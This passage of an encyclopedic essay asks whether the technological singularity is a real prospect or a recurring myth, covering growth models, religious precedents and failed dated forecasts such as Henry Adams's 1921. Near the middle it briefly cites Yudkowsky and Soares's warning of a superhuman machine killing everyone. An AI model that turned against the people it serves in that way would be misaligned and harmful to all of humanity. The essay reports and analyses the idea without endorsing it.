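# The technological singularity: a real prospect or a recurring myth?

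## What "singularity" means and what counts as acceleration

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technological change becomes so fast that human affairs can no longer go on as before. In most current versions, this happens when machines that match or exceed human intelligence take over the work of invention, so that the speed of human thought no longer limits progress. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have developed the idea since the 1950s, but religious and philosophical writers foretold comparable breaks in history long before that. Believers treat the singularity as a forecast based on trends and mechanisms, while many critics regard it as a recurring myth updated with new technology.

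In 2026 the dispute widened to include whether the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected several claims that it had. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Elon Musk had said much the same in January, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) so in October. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in the "foothills". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026).

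The cognitive scientist Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. The Collisons themselves called it fuzzy. The definition matters because the singularity has been under way for a couple of centuries by one common definition and could never arrive by another.

### An obituary and a metaphor

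The word "singularity" comes from a memorial essay that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory and computing who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs, as people knew them, could not continue.

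Ulam's whole account of the talk is that one sentence. He gave no date, did not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity", and did not mention thinking machines. In the sentence before it, he quoted von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter sent with the first draft, that he had written the draft in haste. The sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed, yet later authors have relied on it heavily.

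The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. Near an *essential* singularity, the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. On the next page, Ulam described how von Neumann forecast politics from his vast knowledge of history by "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where they know it. That technique breaks down at a singularity, so the remark may concern the limits of extrapolation as much as the speed of change. Ulam also reported that most of von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War were right, but that his forecast of a new calamity soon after it was wrong.

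### Four senses of the word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine uses of the word "singularity". Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, found three large groups among them, which match the three "schools" that the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) had distinguished.

The oldest meaning is accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technology helps to make more technology, so each generation sees more change than the one before. Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of this claim. The modest form is that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form is that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

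"Singularity" can also mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized this meaning. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote of a point "where our old models must be discarded", because minds greater than ours would be shaping events. Another meaning is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. This is a runaway process in which AI systems design their successors, and each generation is better at the task than the last. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) takes this to be the core meaning.

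To these one must add the strict mathematical sense, a finite-time singularity: the date at which the value of some formula goes to infinity.

People often mix different senses of the word, and Yudkowsky complained that the result is "Singularity paste". He also argued that the strong forms of the three schools contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099. Nobody can make that prediction if the horizon is real, and if an intelligence explosion comes first, progress will be much faster than Moore's law predicts.

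The weaker forms can all be true together, but each can hold where another fails. An economy of human inventors could grow exponentially for centuries without any machine that designs machines. Vinge would not have called that a singularity; without superhuman minds, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A prediction horizon doesn't require acceleration either. Sandberg gives a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly. If humans score 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines match humans in year 45 without ever speeding up. If prediction fails once machines are ahead, the horizon falls at that point.

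An explosion, in turn, need not make all prediction impossible. Yudkowsky illustrates the horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Predicting its exact moves would require playing as well as it does, but even a weak player can predict that it will win. An explosion also need not involve infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) shows that if an AI system's capability A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite on every date. Conversely, a growth model can reach infinity without involving computers. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of population, which Sandberg summarises, more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so the formula for population reaches infinity on a finite date.

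This independence is limited in one respect. A quantity that goes to infinity by a fixed date has to speed up, so the mathematical sense implies that this particular quantity accelerates. But it does not imply the smooth, centuries-long curve of technology as a whole that the first school relies on.

### Doublings that reach a date

Much of the argument depends on the difference between kinds of growth that look alike at the start. Ord describes them with one equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where dA/dt is the speed at which the quantity A grows, k is a constant, and the exponent r determines how strongly the present size of A feeds back into its growth. When r = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear, so A increases by the same amount every year. When r = 1, growth is exponential, so A increases by a constant percentage every year and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, growth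 is hyperbolic, so the percentage rate rises as A grows and each doubling takes less time than the last.

Suppose that three quantities all start at 1 and all reach 2 after two years, and that r = 2 in the hyperbolic case.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
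| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

After one year the hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the three. An observer with only the first two years of slightly noisy data could hardly tell the curves apart, but by the fourth year the differences would be obvious.

The quantity in the hyperbolic column doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, then after three months. Chalmers and Ord both work through this pattern and trace it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that run on the chips they improve. When the chips double in speed, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. The total waiting time in years is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never passes 4 because each new term covers half of the remaining distance. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and the quantity exceeds every finite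 number.

In this example, after twenty doublings the quantity is about a million times its original size, and about two minutes remain before the end of year four. The next doubling has to take one minute and the one after it thirty seconds, even if each requires designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of chips. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the loop without limit. Chalmers says that known physics rules out indefinite increases in speed and intelligence. Sandberg found that "few, if any" people consider infinite progress plausible, and Ord notes that even Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

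Such formulas are still useful because they can be right for a while. Exponential growth describes the early spread of bacteria in a dish very well, although the dish is finite. Ord argues that a hyperbola could likewise fit AI progress better than an exponential, for a short time but across an enormous range of capability, before some limit flattened the curve. Sandberg makes a similar case for treating the infinity as a sign that some change of regime lies ahead. These arguments answer critics who dismiss the whole idea because nothing real becomes infinite. They also limit what believers can infer from the formula. It must stop describing the world by the date it gives, but it does not determine whether a transformation, a plateau or a collapse follows.

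### Three levels of acceleration

"Acceleration" is also ambiguous. An economy that grows by 3% every year adds more output each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. If larger yearly additions counted as acceleration, any steadily growing economy would be accelerating, so for economic output the word should mean a rising percentage growth rate. It also matters what is speeding up, and claims about the singularity tend to conflate three levels.

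Capability acceleration means that AI systems improve at a rising rate on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because progress can accelerate on one measure but not on another. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (October 2026) described TasteVal, a test in which 20 AI models proposed experiments for eight problems in AI development and interpreted the results, with 24 human specialists for comparison. The leading models' efficiency, measured by how little computing they needed for their experiments to match the human result, had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The researchers found no such acceleration in final performance, for which they put the doubling time at 14.6 months.

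Research acceleration means that discoveries in a field arrive at a rising rate. The clearest recent candidate is mathematics. Kahn reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers in October 2026 that addressed more than 370 open problems. Acceleration across the sciences is still a forecast. Clark said at the IMF meetings that "the singularity is here", but *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that he expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years".

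Civilisational acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate at which output, health, energy use, institutions and daily life change. Output is the easiest of these to check, and by that measure 2026 looks ordinary. The IMF put world growth for the year at 3.1%, and its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year if countries handle it well, as ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) reported. At 3.1% the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and with the full half point it would double in a little under 20. If it lasted, that would be a real and valuable acceleration, but no one new to the debate would call it a singularity.

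Evidence for one level is not yet evidence for the next, because each level adds tasks that better AI may not shorten. A proof takes only thinking and checking, but a new drug has to be tested in patients over months or years. A task that cannot be sped up, and so delays everything that depends on it, is a weak link. Delays differ even within the AI industry. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest lag, the time it takes to train a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires building factories. Software could therefore improve rapidly for years while chip production barely improved.

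Because of the same delays, sceptics should not read too much into a growth rate of 3.1%. Even if AI became far more capable in 2026, the effect on world output would come later. But believers who appeal to the delay should say how long they expect it to last, since otherwise no economic figure could ever be evidence against their claim.

### Two senses of "myth"

In everyday speech a myth is a false story, but scholars of religion and culture also use the word for a story that gives a group meaning and direction. *From Here to Banality* (Mosco, 2002), a study of the hopes people attached to the early internet, treats myths as "living transcendent stories that help us to cope with life's contradictions". IFTF's *The Digital Sublime*, a review of Mosco's book of that name, repeats the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's remark that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead".

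MacIntyre's formula goes too far for a dated forecast. The claim that machines will outdo human researchers by 2030 will turn out to be true or false, however comforting anyone finds it. But a story can be both a forecast and a myth in the second sense, so we need to ask both whether it is true and what it does for the people who tell it. Mosco's own subject, cyberspace, shows that answering one question does not settle the other. Enthusiasts said that cyberspace would end history, geography and politics. The network did spread across the world and became, in Mosco's word, banal, but history, geography and politics carried on.

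"It is a myth" therefore contradicts "it will happen" only if "myth" means a falsehood. Showing that talk of the singularity resembles a salvation story explains part of its appeal, but a critic must still address the evidence from chips and growth curves. Even a steep curve does not show that the hopes attached to it are reasonable. A compelling story can also influence investors and governments, as Mosco argues that myths of cyberspace influenced communication policy, and the resulting investment may bring about part of what was predicted.

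## Salvation through technology: Fedorov, Teilhard and the charge of disguised religion

The hope that people might break out of ordinary history by their own efforts is older than the computer. Three writers expressed it in ways comparable to the singularity: the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician of the French Enlightenment; Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow; and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist. Fedorov and Teilhard were devout Christians, but Condorcet regarded priestly religion as an enemy of reason, which complicates the claim that the singularity is religion in disguise.

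### Condorcet's two meanings of "indefinite"

Condorcet wrote *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* in hiding after the revolutionary authorities ordered his arrest. He died in a prison cell in 1794, and the book appeared a year later. It divides history into nine epochs and adds a tenth for the future. Condorcet defended the addition as ordinary induction, arguing that if people can foresee natural events from known laws, or with fair probability from experience alone, it is not fanciful to sketch mankind's future from its history.

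Condorcet reduced his hopes to three: an end to inequality between nations, more equality within each nation, and the real improvement of human beings themselves. He hoped to achieve them mostly through social means, such as education for everyone, equal rights for women, confederations of nations that would make war obsolete, probability theory applied to politics, and a universal language of signs for the sciences. In the final chapter, which the historian Comegna reprints in *Progress Guaranteed*, he argued that people would live longer with better food and housing, medicine that ends contagious disease, and the disappearance of both destitution and enormous wealth. He thought death might one day come only from extraordinary accidents or from a slow decay of the vital powers, and that nobody could say how late that decay might begin.

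Condorcet ruled out immortality, although Comegna's introduction credits him with the prospect of "vanquishing death itself". "Certainly man will not become immortal," he wrote, before giving "indefinite" two exact meanings. The average length of life might rise for ever towards a limit that it never passes, as in the series 60, 70, 75, 77.5, which approaches 80. Or it might eventually pass any given number, as it would if it rose by one year every century. Condorcet said that nobody yet knew which of these was true. Neither curve reaches infinity on a particular date, so neither is a finite-time singularity. The 1802 English translation calls the perfectibility of man "absolutely infinite" in the introduction, where Condorcet's French has *indéfinie*, so anyone who reads only that page will think he claimed more than he did.

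He set no date, but he thought one of the "grand revolutions of the human race" was near. He anticipated an obvious objection, that a growing and longer-lived population might outrun its food. He thought the danger remote, and he expected that by then people would feel a duty to give their descendants happiness and not merely existence. Thomas Malthus was not satisfied, and wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) in direct response.

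The record since then is mixed. Life expectancy at birth in France has more than doubled since the 1790s, vaccination has eradicated smallpox, and women in most countries have gained many of the rights Condorcet wanted for them. But he also wrote that progress could never go backwards while the earth kept its place in the solar system, and he expected nations to gradually give up war. Events in the twentieth century counted against both predictions.

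### Fedorov and the raising of the dead

Fedorov (1829–1903) made a duty of what Condorcet had ruled out. He worked for 25 years at the Rumiantsev Museum in Moscow and taught the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later a pioneer of the theory of spaceflight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov* describes his "common task" as the physical resurrection of everyone who had ever died, through future science and technology. He thought immortality for the living alone was not enough, because a dead parent, unlike a citizen, cannot be replaced, and remembering the dead is different from having them back. In his view, loving one's ancestors means grieving their deaths and therefore wanting them literally alive again.

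Chepurin and Dubilet link Fedorov's project to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, which led him to call for the study of nature as a "death-bearing force". He blamed the persistence of such disasters on a division between people who think and people who work. Scholars, in his view, treated crop failure, disease and death as matters for a few specialists, or for nobody. He therefore wanted the unlearned to demand that the learned become a temporary task force for the Kingdom of God, whose work would include bringing the blind forces of nature under rational control and settling the universe. Fedorov also wrote of gathering the scattered particles of the dead, but he had no procedure for doing it and set no deadline.

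Fedorov's thought was openly religious. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov distinguished two Russian words that differ by a single sound. *Voskresenie* is the resurrection that God brings about for human beings, and *voskreshenie* is the active raising of the dead, which God accomplishes through them. Fedorov held that Christianity had set mankind the active task. He warned that if people refused to unite, God would raise the dead without their help, but would then save only an elect and punish everyone else for ever. He said that he believed this literally. Technology was thus a way to avert the Last Judgement as it is usually understood. His harshest critics were Christian thinkers such as Georges Florovsky, while some materialists were rather friendly.

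### Teilhard's Omega Point

Teilhard (1881–1955) wanted to show that evolution and Christian hope point the same way. His church superiors kept him from publishing his main philosophical works, most of which appeared only after his death. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he held that evolution had continued after the human body appeared and was now entering a new phase through society.

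Teilhard argued, roughly, that matter forms ever more complex structures, from molecules to cells to animals with brains, and that consciousness deepens as complexity grows. In his view, humans have filled the globe and can no longer spread out, so they press together and link up, forming what he called the noosphere, a layer of shared thought around the earth. In his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he counted radio, television and the new electronic computers among the technologies drawing minds together. By 1951, in *The Transformation and Continuation in Man of the Mechanism of Evolution*, he expected growing technology and closer social bonds to carry mankind on to an "ultra-hominization". He believed that all this converges on the Omega Point, which he identified with God.

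Teilhard mainly wanted to overcome separateness, and death only along with it. In *The End of the World* he compared the final union with God to a tranquil ocean in which each drop is still aware of being itself. He gave no date for this union, but in *The Phenomenon of Man*, his best-known book, he put an immense stretch of time between the present earth and its final state, though he expected evolution to speed up. He did not think the outcome was automatic. In *The Future of Mankind* he wrote that people will not survive in the realm ahead unless they develop all their powers of common vision.

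Teilhard offered something like a mechanism, but no measure of consciousness that would let anyone check whether it was rising as he claimed. Evolutionary biologists such as George Gaylord Simpson did not accept that evolution was heading toward a goal. Teilhard saw no conflict with Christian doctrine, and wrote that his account was no more opposed to the second coming of Christ than palaeontology is to the Creation.

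In *The Physics of Immortality*, the American physicist Frank Tipler identified the Omega Point with the final singularity of a collapsing universe, as the scholar of religion Krüger (2021) recounts in *"The Singularity is near!"*. Tipler said that the amount of information processed goes to infinity as that moment approaches, and he promised that the dead would live again as computer simulations. The theory combines Fedorov's goal, Teilhard's name for the end and a true mathematical infinity. However, it requires the universe to collapse, and since 1998 astronomers have had good evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up.

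### The charge of secularised eschatology

Several scholars have argued that the singularity is an eschatology, a doctrine of the end of history and what comes after it, with the word "God" taken out. The historian David Noble made a broad version of this case in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that from about the ninth century some Christian writers in the West began to treat the mechanical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost. He traced this hope through Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. If he is right, Fedorov was not an exception, and engineers who have never read theology are carrying on a theological project.

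Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) makes a narrower comparison, between the popular writings of roboticists and futurists and apocalyptic texts such as the Books of Daniel and Revelation. He found in both a cosmos split between opposed forces, alienation from the present world, the promise of a new one, and the desire for immortality.

Mareš (2026), a Czech scholar of internet culture, draws on both books in *Technological Singularity* and finds four motifs of mythical narrative in the singularity story. The story begins with a prophecy, the prediction itself, with Ray Kurzweil as the prophet. An identity crisis follows, because humans are no longer the most intelligent beings. The third motif is a threshold or "liminal" phase, a term from the anthropologist Victor Turner for the stage of a rite at which people are no longer what they were but not yet what they will become. The last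 is salvation, as a posthuman existence beyond death. Mareš also pairs the hopeful version of the story, "AI paradise", with the catastrophic one, "cyber-apocalypse", and argues that each strengthens the other.

Mareš writes that the story's influence on expectations matters, rather than whether the singularity will occur. That claim is about what the story does for people and has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct. In his conclusion, though, he calls the promises of the singularity "unfulfillable", which the four motifs do not support. For that he would have to rely on the technical objections he also reports, such as the scientist Vaclav Smil's argument that every exponential curve eventually levels off or declines. Krüger is more cautious. He states that he is not judging whether the singularity is feasible, and he finds some earlier verdicts of "mere faith" undifferentiated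 and polemical.

### Löwith, Blumenberg and the ownership of progress

An older quarrel between two German philosophers about the idea of progress lies behind the charge. Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the ancient Greeks had seen no overall goal in history, and that Jewish and Christian writers introduced the idea that events were leading up to a final fulfilment. In his account, philosophers from Voltaire to Marx, including Condorcet, kept the goal but dropped God. He concluded that modern faith in progress is Christian hope in secular form, without the belief that once supported it.

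Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*. He pointed out that in Christian doctrine God ends history by interrupting it from outside, whereas believers in progress extend into the future a process they think is already under way. He also found another origin for the idea of progress. Astronomers had learned that their accuracy depended on observations gathered over many generations, and seventeenth-century critics had argued over whether modern authors could equal the ancients. These were limited claims about particular fields, and they owed nothing to the Last Judgement. Blumenberg added that "secularisation" had first meant the seizure of church property, so anyone who accuses modern thinkers of a similar theft has to show that they actually took the idea from Christianity, not just that the two ideas are alike.

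Blumenberg did not deny the likeness. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for, and that they kept asking after they no longer accepted the Christian answer. Modern thinkers felt obliged to provide a new one, so they stretched a modest idea of progress to cover all of history. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", in which a new idea takes the position that an old one has vacated.

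Condorcet's text fits Blumenberg better than Löwith. He argued from the constancy of natural laws and from the historical record, and he needed no intervention from outside. Yet he went well beyond any record when he wrote that nature has joined truth, happiness and virtue by a chain that nobody can break. The last page of the book describes the contemplation of mankind's future as an "asylum" for the persecuted philosopher, the sort of comfort that belief in providence used to provide. This comfort did not include personal rescue, since Condorcet did not expect to see the better world or to live for ever.

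The belief in acceleration has similarly mixed origins. Krüger quotes the eighteenth-century historian Edward Gibbon, who described progress as "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". He also cites the scholar of religion Ernst Benz, who argued that the expectation that time will speed up came from Christian accounts of salvation. Krüger adds the American myth of the frontier as another source. For him, the new element in the singularity is an absolute limit that nobody can see past. This limit makes the singularity harder to defend with Blumenberg's argument than ordinary progress, because it restores the break in history that Condorcet had done without. Blumenberg's main distinction still partly holds, though, because the break is supposed to come from machines that people build.

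### How far the resemblance holds

The two stories are alike in several respects, since both divide time into a before and an after, promise victory over death, and have a minority who read the signs while everyone else carries on as usual. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which Krüger quotes, a character dismisses the singularity as "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". Some believers have made the comparison easy. In the *Singularitarian Principles*, which he began in 1999, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky promised "life without bound, without end", even though he insisted on a sharp line between the singularity and religion.

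The religious idea of the elect is a weaker parallel. In Revelation, God separates the saved from the damned by how they have lived. Writers on the singularity who promise immortality offer it to every living human being, whatever that person did or believed. Krüger finds this idea of universal salvation stated explicitly only among the Unitarian Universalists, but Fedorov had also preferred "complete and universal salvation" to a heaven for the righteous. Singularity writers mostly leave out the dead, who mattered most to Fedorov. In their accounts, being saved depends on living until immortality becomes possible.

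Another difference is that Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, while Vinge holds that we cannot foresee what follows the singularity.

A larger difference is that the singularity comes with an argument that critics can attack step by step. Good's intelligence explosion depends on a machine that designs machines better than people do. A critic can reply that such a machine is impossible, or that each improvement will be harder to find than the last. The prediction that an angel will blow a trumpet has no comparable steps to dispute. Krüger compares Kurzweil's lists of milestones with the omens in Revelation, but someone who shares none of Kurzweil's hopes can measure a computer's speed and may find that it falls short of his forecast.

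In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess objects that Hegel, Teilhard and Kurzweil all describe history as growing toward a built-in goal, as an acorn grows into an oak. He argues that no one could confirm or refute such a story without standing outside history and seeing the whole of it. He is right about the Omega Point, and about any claim that the universe is meant to wake up. But his objection does not apply to the claim that machines will outperform human scientists by a certain year, because people can check that when the year comes.

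Believers in the singularity who expect disaster fit the religious pattern least well. In 2025 Yudkowsky, who was no longer an optimist, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Mareš places such warnings in the tradition of the Last Judgement. But the destruction in Revelation serves a judgement, and the faithful survive it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the machine kills everyone, including the people who gave the warning, because it has no use for them. They also call for a worldwide halt to AI development, whereas people who expect the Last Judgement do not usually try to prevent it. Fedorov is the nearest precedent, since he also thought that united action could avert the worst ending, but he believed God would still raise the dead if it failed.

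If promises of paradise and predictions of extinction both count as the same myth, so will many other forecasts. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* prophesies atomic bombs, a war that destroys the old order, a period of upheaval, and a world government that brings lasting peace. The plot contains something close to all four of Mareš's motifs. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next year, and later helped persuade the American government that a bomb was possible. Atomic bombs were built, but no world government followed. Nobody could have predicted from the story's structure which forecast would come true. Physics supported the forecast of the weapon more solidly than anything supported the forecast of peace.

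### What a religious origin can and cannot prove

Even if it were proven that the idea of the singularity descends from Christian hope, this would not show that the singularity won't happen, because a belief with dubious origins can still be true. Johannes Kepler searched the heavens for harmonies that God had put there, and his laws of planetary motion are correct to a very good approximation.

A belief's origins matter in a more limited way when they suggest that people would have held it whatever the facts were. Krüger reports that in 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented observations on colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers. Almost all the futurists she looked at expected immortality to arrive within their own lifetimes, when they would be about 70, regardless of how old they were or when they made the prediction. If people choose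 their dates this way, the dates follow from the forecasters' birth years and are not evidence of when the technology will arrive.

Maes's sample was informal, however, and later work supports only part of the suspicion. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assembled 257 predictions about AI. Among people who gave dates, experts agreed with one another no more than journalists and other outsiders did, and the most common answer in both groups was about twenty years away. A prediction that stays twenty years away no matter when it is made carries little information. But Armstrong and Sotala also looked for Maes's pattern, in which forecasters place AI just before their own expected deaths, and did not find it. Two of the best-known enthusiasts, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, grew more cautious with age, and both came to expect superhuman AI no earlier than 2050. Minsky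 was in his eighties when he reached that view, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for it.

The best argument from resemblance is therefore statistical. Many people have announced an imminent end to history, and history has continued. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred such forecasts had all failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a track record, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. It gives the next forecast a probability of 1 in 102, or about 1%. That low probability is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but such evidence should still change the estimate. Evidence 50 times as likely to turn up if the forecast were true as if it were false would raise the probability to about 33%.

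The starting figure also depends on which forecasts we count. A critic who groups the singularity with failed predictions of the second coming will start near zero, while a believer who groups it with flight and nuclear energy, which also had a stated mechanism and many confident doubters, will start much higher. The singularity's resemblance to religion supports the critic's grouping and its stated mechanism supports the believer's, so choosing between them requires judging how good the mechanism is. The long run of failed forecasts is also weaker evidence against predicted extinction than against promised paradise, because nobody would have been left to record an extinction forecast that came true.

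Some forecasts of this kind have not yet expired. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Mareš calls this "remarkably prescient" in view of the chatbots that reached the public around 2023. That is generous, since those chatbots were not superhuman minds and the human era did not end. The AI-generated mathematics of 2026 supports Vinge's forecast better. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, so his forecast has about four years left.

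## Two predicted limits that have passed: Henry Adams's 1921 and von Foerster's 2026

Vinge's deadline is still ahead, but the dates of two earlier forecasts, both based on formulas, have passed. The American historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 that human thought might reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the world's population would go to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Adams chose his curve almost freely, whereas von Foerster's group fitted theirs to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve stayed close to the real population for about three decades, so its failure is more instructive than that of Adams's.

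### Adams and the power of coal

In his later years, Adams (1838–1918) looked for physical laws of history. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he measured the progress of society by the power people got from coal. He roughly estimated that this power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. The tonnage of coal need only have risen about 16- to 21-fold, because better engines got three or four times as much power from a ton in 1900 as in 1840. Adams compared this rate with the growth in power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought was close enough.

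This is a reasonable attempt at measurement so far, but a steady ten-year doubling is only exponential growth. To establish a law of acceleration, Adams needed the doublings to have been slower in earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He suggested that power might have doubled every fifty years in the eighteenth century, or perhaps every twenty-five, since the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He proposed a rule of squares for the growth of the mind because it was simple and convenient, and he conceded that any other formula would do as well.

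Adams also projected the ten-year doubling into the future. He wrote that every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that bombs would double in force and number each decade for as long as the rate held. The discovery of radium had convinced him that every atom contained energy, and the atomic bombs of 1945 proved him right about that. But the doubling did not continue. Ten doublings would have multiplied the world's use of power about a thousandfold during the twentieth century. Energy use grew only roughly tenfold, and improvements in engine efficiency were too small to account for the difference.

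### The square root of a period of history

Adams derived a date from his law in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a 1909 essay. His brother Brooks published it in Adams's posthumous *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had worked out the conditions under which a substance changes between solid, liquid and vapour. Adams treated human thought as such a substance and looked for the moments when it had changed state.

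Adams identified a religious phase that ran from prehistory to about 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes began a mechanical phase. An electric phase followed around 1900, as physicists adopted ideas about electromagnetism and radiation that an educated layman could no longer follow. He predicted that an "ethereal" phase would come next, named after the ether, the invisible medium through which most physicists of the time thought light travelled. In this phase, thought would deal only with itself, as pure mathematics and metaphysics.

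Adams assumed that thought in each phase moves at the square of its average speed in the phase before, so he inferred that each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The mechanical phase had taken 300 years. The square root of 300 is 17.3, which Adams rounded up to 17.5, so the electric phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4.2, so the ethereal phase would bring thought to its limit in 1921. Applied backward, the rule gives 300 squared, or 90,000 years, for the religious phase, not far from the hundred thousand years that anthropologists wanted for the age of human thought.

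The answer depends heavily on when the mechanical phase ended, and Adams considered three possibilities.

| End of the mechanical phase | Its length (years) | Electric phase (years) | Ethereal phase (years) | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 270 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| 2000 | 400 | 20 | 4.5 | 2024–25 |

Adams gave the last date himself, as "about 2025", and remarked that the extra hundred years made a negligible difference to the final term of the series. The ethereal phase does grow by only about four months, but the date moves by more than a century. He also thought a physicist might well end the mechanical phase in 1870, because the dynamo came into use at about that time, but he did not calculate the result. That would put the limit of thought in 1890, nineteen years before he wrote the essay.

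A worse fault is that the rule's result depends on the unit of time, and nothing in history makes the year the right unit. In centuries, the mechanical phase lasted 3, so the electric phase would last the square root of 3, or 1.73 centuries, and end in 2073. In months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, so the electric phase would have lasted 60 months and ended in 1905.

Adams's rule also does not lead to a finite-time singularity, because its phases, unlike Solomonoff's waiting times for faster chips, do not add up to a finite total. After the ethereal phase, the rule gives phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and later ones approach one year each, so the series never ends. The year 1921 was the end only because Adams stopped there, although his own list of substances continued past the ether to space and "hyper-space". Carried one step further into the past, the rule gives 8.1 billion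 years for the phase of animal instinct, nearly twice the age of the earth.

Adams wrote that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and he left it to physicists to find the true formula. He suggested that after the limit, thought might enter an indefinitely long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour. Neither happened in 1921. Physicists were by then giving up the ether, which Einstein had made unnecessary in 1905, and they produced quantum mechanics a few years later. Adams deserves credit for noticing that physics was becoming more abstract and harder for outsiders to follow, but that observation did not depend on his square-root calculation. He could have arrived at almost any date, because he was free to choose the boundaries, the unit, the rule and the number of phases.

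### A species that cooperates

Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, all from the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* on 4 November 1960. They started from the ordinary mathematics of animal populations, in which *a* is births minus deaths per head per year. If *a* is constant, the population grows exponentially. In a bottle of fruit flies, *a* falls as the bottle fills because the flies compete for food, so the population follows an S-shaped curve that levels off.

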